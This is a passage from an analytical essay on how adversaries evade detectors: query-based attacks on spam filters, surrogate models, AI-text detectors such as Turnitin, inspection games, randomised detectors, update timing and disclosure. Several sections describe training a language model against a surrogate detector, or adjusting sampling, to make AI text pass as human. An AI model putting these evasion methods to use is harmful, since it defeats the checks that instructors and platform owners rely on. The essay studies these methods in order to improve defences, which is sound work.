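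They tried this on the two Hotmail filters from the good word study, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives medians.

| Words the adversary could change | Naive Bayes: words changed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words changed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
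| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

In more than half the runs, the evasion the search found took at most 17% more effort than the easiest one possible, and it never took more than 50% more. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never started. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer would probably overcome this problem.

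Thousands of test messages from one account should be easy to notice. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) suggests that an online service could watch incoming queries for patterns typical of evasion or copying. But an adversary can spread the queries over many accounts.

Feedback can also leak in ways the filter's owner didn't intend. A tracking pixel, a tiny image that the recipient's email program fetches from the sender's server, tells the sender that the message reached the inbox. The news site 150sec reports that this feedback cut the number of words spammers needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty. An email program can stop this leak by not loading images automatically.

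### Practising on a substitute

An adversary can make fewer queries to the target by developing attacks on a surrogate model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training a surrogate on the target's outputs, so the adversary doesn't need a large labelled dataset. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough to make Amazon's classification service misclassify 96% of altered inputs and Google's 89%. These were general-purpose services, and a purpose-built detector might be harder to copy.

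*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a theoretical reason to expect such copying to work. If the owner can efficiently learn to tell good items from bad, the adversary can apply the same method to items labelled with the owner's verdicts. The adversary's task is easier in one respect, because they know that some classifier of the owner's type matches those verdicts exactly, while the owner may have no classifier that matches the truth exactly. With enough verdicts, the adversary can therefore copy the classifier as precisely as they like. However, the proof covers only agreement on ordinary items, and an evasive item may be unlike any of them.

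What an attacker learns without the target detector's verdicts carries over to it less well. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small language model against a surrogate based on one of the best detectors in a 2025 competition. The surrogate classified 65 of the trained model's 66 texts as human when the model had up to ten attempts per text, and 39 when it had one. Before training, the figure was 1 of 66. In the 2026 competition, which used detectors the team had never seen, its two entries came sixth and seventh, around the middle of the ranking. The model had apparently learned quirks of the surrogate, and its texts had also become shorter, simpler and more repetitive.

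### Text detectors with open and restricted access

Anyone can submit text to some commercial detectors. *GradEscape* (2025) describes training surrogate models on the verdicts of two of them, Sapling and Scribbr, in order to attack those services. The researchers suspected that Scribbr relied at least partly on statistical measures, unlike their surrogate.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, shows its AI score only to instructors and administrators. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says that an instructor with concerns about a student's work can share the report. By then the student has handed in the essay and can learn little from one result about how the detector behaves.

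Somebody with access to an instructor's account could get around the restriction and run tests. A student could also practise on a public detector, although the competition result suggests that this would only partly carry over to Turnitin. It is hard to know how much protection Turnitin gains, because outsiders can't easily test a detector they can't query.

Restricting queries also doesn't help with weaknesses that many detectors share. For example, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that both GPTZero and Pangram have difficulty with text from base models. Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, lowered detection rates across several detectors by adjusting how a model picks its next word. They used no detector's verdicts and reported a negligible loss of quality.

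### Random inspections

Some checks, such as expert review, are too expensive to apply to every item. Inspection games, a part of game theory, model how to use a limited number of checks against somebody who expects them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their use in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a violator gains 10 if nobody catches them and loses 90 if somebody does. If the inspector audits a share *p* of items, and an audit catches a violation with probability *d*, the violator's expected payoff is

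10(1 − *pd*) − 90*pd* = 10 − 100*pd*.

Complying has a payoff of 0, so violating has a lower expected payoff only if *pd* is above 0.1. Perfect audits (*d* = 1) deter violations if the audit rate is above 10%. Audits that catch half of violations (*d* = 0.5) need a rate above 20%. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines deterrence in this way, as the violator expecting to gain less from breaking the rules than from following them.

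The inspector can publish the audit rate as long as nobody can predict which items the audits will cover, because a violator who knew the selection would misbehave on the other items. The random draw therefore works like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

The penalty matters as much as the audit rate. If a violator who is caught loses only 10, the expected payoff is 10 − 20*pd*. Audits that catch half of violations can't make this negative, even if they cover every item. A spammer who loses only a cheap domain is in roughly this position. A student who could be expelled has much more to lose. But heavier penalties do more harm when an audit finds an innocent person guilty.

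Random inspections work less well if the violator can tell when the inspector has run out of them. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the violator can count. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, the inspector has one visit to use over two weeks, and a visit always catches a violation in the same week. If the inspector uses the visit in week 1, the violator can act in week 2 without being caught.

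The inspector's best plan is to visit in week 1 with probability 1/11 and otherwise in week 2. Violating in week 1 then has an expected payoff of 10 × 10/11 − 90 × 1/11, which is 10/11. Waiting has the same expected payoff, because there is a 1/11 chance that the inspector has already used the visit and the violator can gain 10 safely. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to such a plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. In this example, the violator's expected gain falls to less than 1.

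### Randomising the detector

An owner can also choose at random which detector checks an item. Vorobeychik and Li modelled an owner with two classifiers and an adversary who learns from their mixed verdicts. Against targeted attacks, in which the adversary designs an item to fool one of the classifiers, the owner's best policy was to use each classifier half the time, even if one was more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many items at once, the best policy was usually to use the more accurate classifier every time. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, closer to a targeted one.

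Even the best random policy may achieve little. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of items, the model assumes that an item designed to fool one also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. A targeted attack on an even mixture then succeeds with probability

½ + ½(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2.

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of items can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Worse classifiers might disagree more often, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using them. In tests on Enron emails, an even mixture of two classifiers that used different features was harder to copy than a single classifier. The advantage faded as the classifiers received more training data, because they became more alike.

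Randomness can even help an adversary who can retry without penalty. If a detector catches a certain item 90% of the time, an adversary who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. Resubmitting an item doesn't help against a detector that always gives it the same verdict. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage gained by retrying the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

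They also replaced the random choices in three published defences for image classifiers with fixed ones. Two of the defences worked about as well as before. The third classified 67% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the random version, but alternating between three fixed noise patterns recovered the lost accuracy. Most of the protection therefore came from parts of the defences other than randomness.

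Randomness also makes testing harder, since an attack may fail only because the tester hasn't accounted for the randomness. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to first check that the attack works with the random choices fixed. They warn that even a huge number of possible random choices may add little protection, because an input that beats a moderate number of them often beats the rest too.

Some earlier work was more favourable to randomness. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and use of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. This improved its resistance to evasion on spam and network-intrusion data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes using random verdicts to mislead an adversary probing a detector.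 These findings may be compatible with those of Lucas and colleagues, since random verdicts can make an evasion harder to work out but help an adversary who already has an item that sometimes passes and who loses nothing when it is blocked.

### The race between updates and adaptation

Retraining limits how long an evasion stays useful. Suppose the owner updates the detector every *u* days, and the adversary needs *a* days after each update to find a new evasion. Evasion then works for a share

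(*u* − *a*)/*u*

of the time, or never if *a* is at least as large as *u*. An adversary who needs 2 days succeeds for 5 days in 7 against weekly updates, and never against daily ones.

This assumes that every update reaches all users at once and breaks every existing evasion, and that the adversary has no others in reserve and must start again each time. If only one daily update in ten breaks a given evasion, the evasion lasts ten days on average. If the adversary then needs two days to find the next one, and updates don't disrupt that work, evasion succeeds for about ten days in twelve. The owner would be better off with weekly updates that always worked.

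Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat a filter today would still help tomorrow. The competition result suggests that some of that knowledge would. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained against a detector based on the previous year's data and had only moderate success against the new detectors. But the new detectors also differed in design, so the passage of time may not have been the main obstacle.

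Antivirus companies update their malware protection very often. Microsoft says that the cloud protection in its Defender antivirus is always on and that it updates the detection engine monthly. According to the blog inthecloud247, Defender's security intelligence, which covers the latest threats, changes several times a day. An attacker who needs two days to evade the detector may still get ahead of these updates, because attackers can test new malware in private and an update may not catch a file that no defender has seen. Fast updates are also risky because a faulty one could cause an outage, and inthecloud247 recommends not sending updates to all devices at once.

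Attackers can also finish before the detector is updated, even if it is updated daily. According to industry figures quoted by SecurityWeek, the average phishing attack stayed online for 73 hours in the second half of 2010 and for under 12 hours a year later. Defenders may have been taking sites down faster, but eWeek's *Google discovers 9,500 new malicious sites every day* reports that some phishers stayed online for less than an hour to avoid detection.

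Updates to AI-text detectors can be much less frequent. The release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* list improvements to its main detector in October 2025 and February 2026, and Turnitin announced another in October 2026. It began detecting humanizers in August 2025, about 20 months after it began detecting AI paraphrasing. If updates came every four months and each one broke every evasion, an adversary who needed two days to find a new one could still have a working evasion 98% of the time.

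Turnitin has good reason not to rush updates, because retraining on humanized text can raise the false positive rate. Turnitin says it tests the detector before each update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release, to keep false positives below 1%.

An update doesn't change existing reports, so an essay that evaded the detector stays unflagged unless somebody resubmits it. Routine rescoring would remove much of the adversary's advantage, because a student can't rewrite an essay after handing it in. It would also give innocent students' essays more chances to be wrongly flagged.

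### Whether to publish how a detector works

Turnitin refuses to name the humanizers its detector can recognise, because a list would make evasion easier. It does list the AI models it can detect, the newest from March 2026. Many students would never run thousands of tests, so a published list of humanizers could tell them things they wouldn't have found out themselves. Even temporary secrecy can help. If it raises the time an adversary needs from two days to five, and the detector is updated weekly, evasion works for two days a week instead of five.

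Publication is also hard to undo, and adversaries may adapt faster than the owner can update the detector. Deepfakes with more natural blinking appeared within weeks of the paper on blink detection, while Turnitin's updates are months apart. Knowing a detector's design can also make an attack more effective, as it did with MELON's hidden prompt.

One argument for openness is that detectors tested only by their designers have a poor record. Outside researchers found serious flaws in many image detectors and prompt filters because the designers had published enough detail to make attacks possible. Otherwise, people might have kept relying on those detectors until an adversary found the same flaws and told no one. Lowd and Meek believed that the only way to fix current classifiers was to learn their vulnerabilities.

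Secrecy may also do more to keep out honest testers than to stop determined adversaries, who can buy the product, borrow an account or train a surrogate. People accused because of a detector's score have little chance of challenging it if no independent party can examine how the detector performs.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for details that save an adversary work, such as a list of recognised humanizers or unlimited access to scores. It is much weaker for error rates. Knowing that a detector flags one in a hundred innocent papers doesn't help anyone evade it, and Turnitin could let independent researchers check that figure in confidence without showing students any scores.
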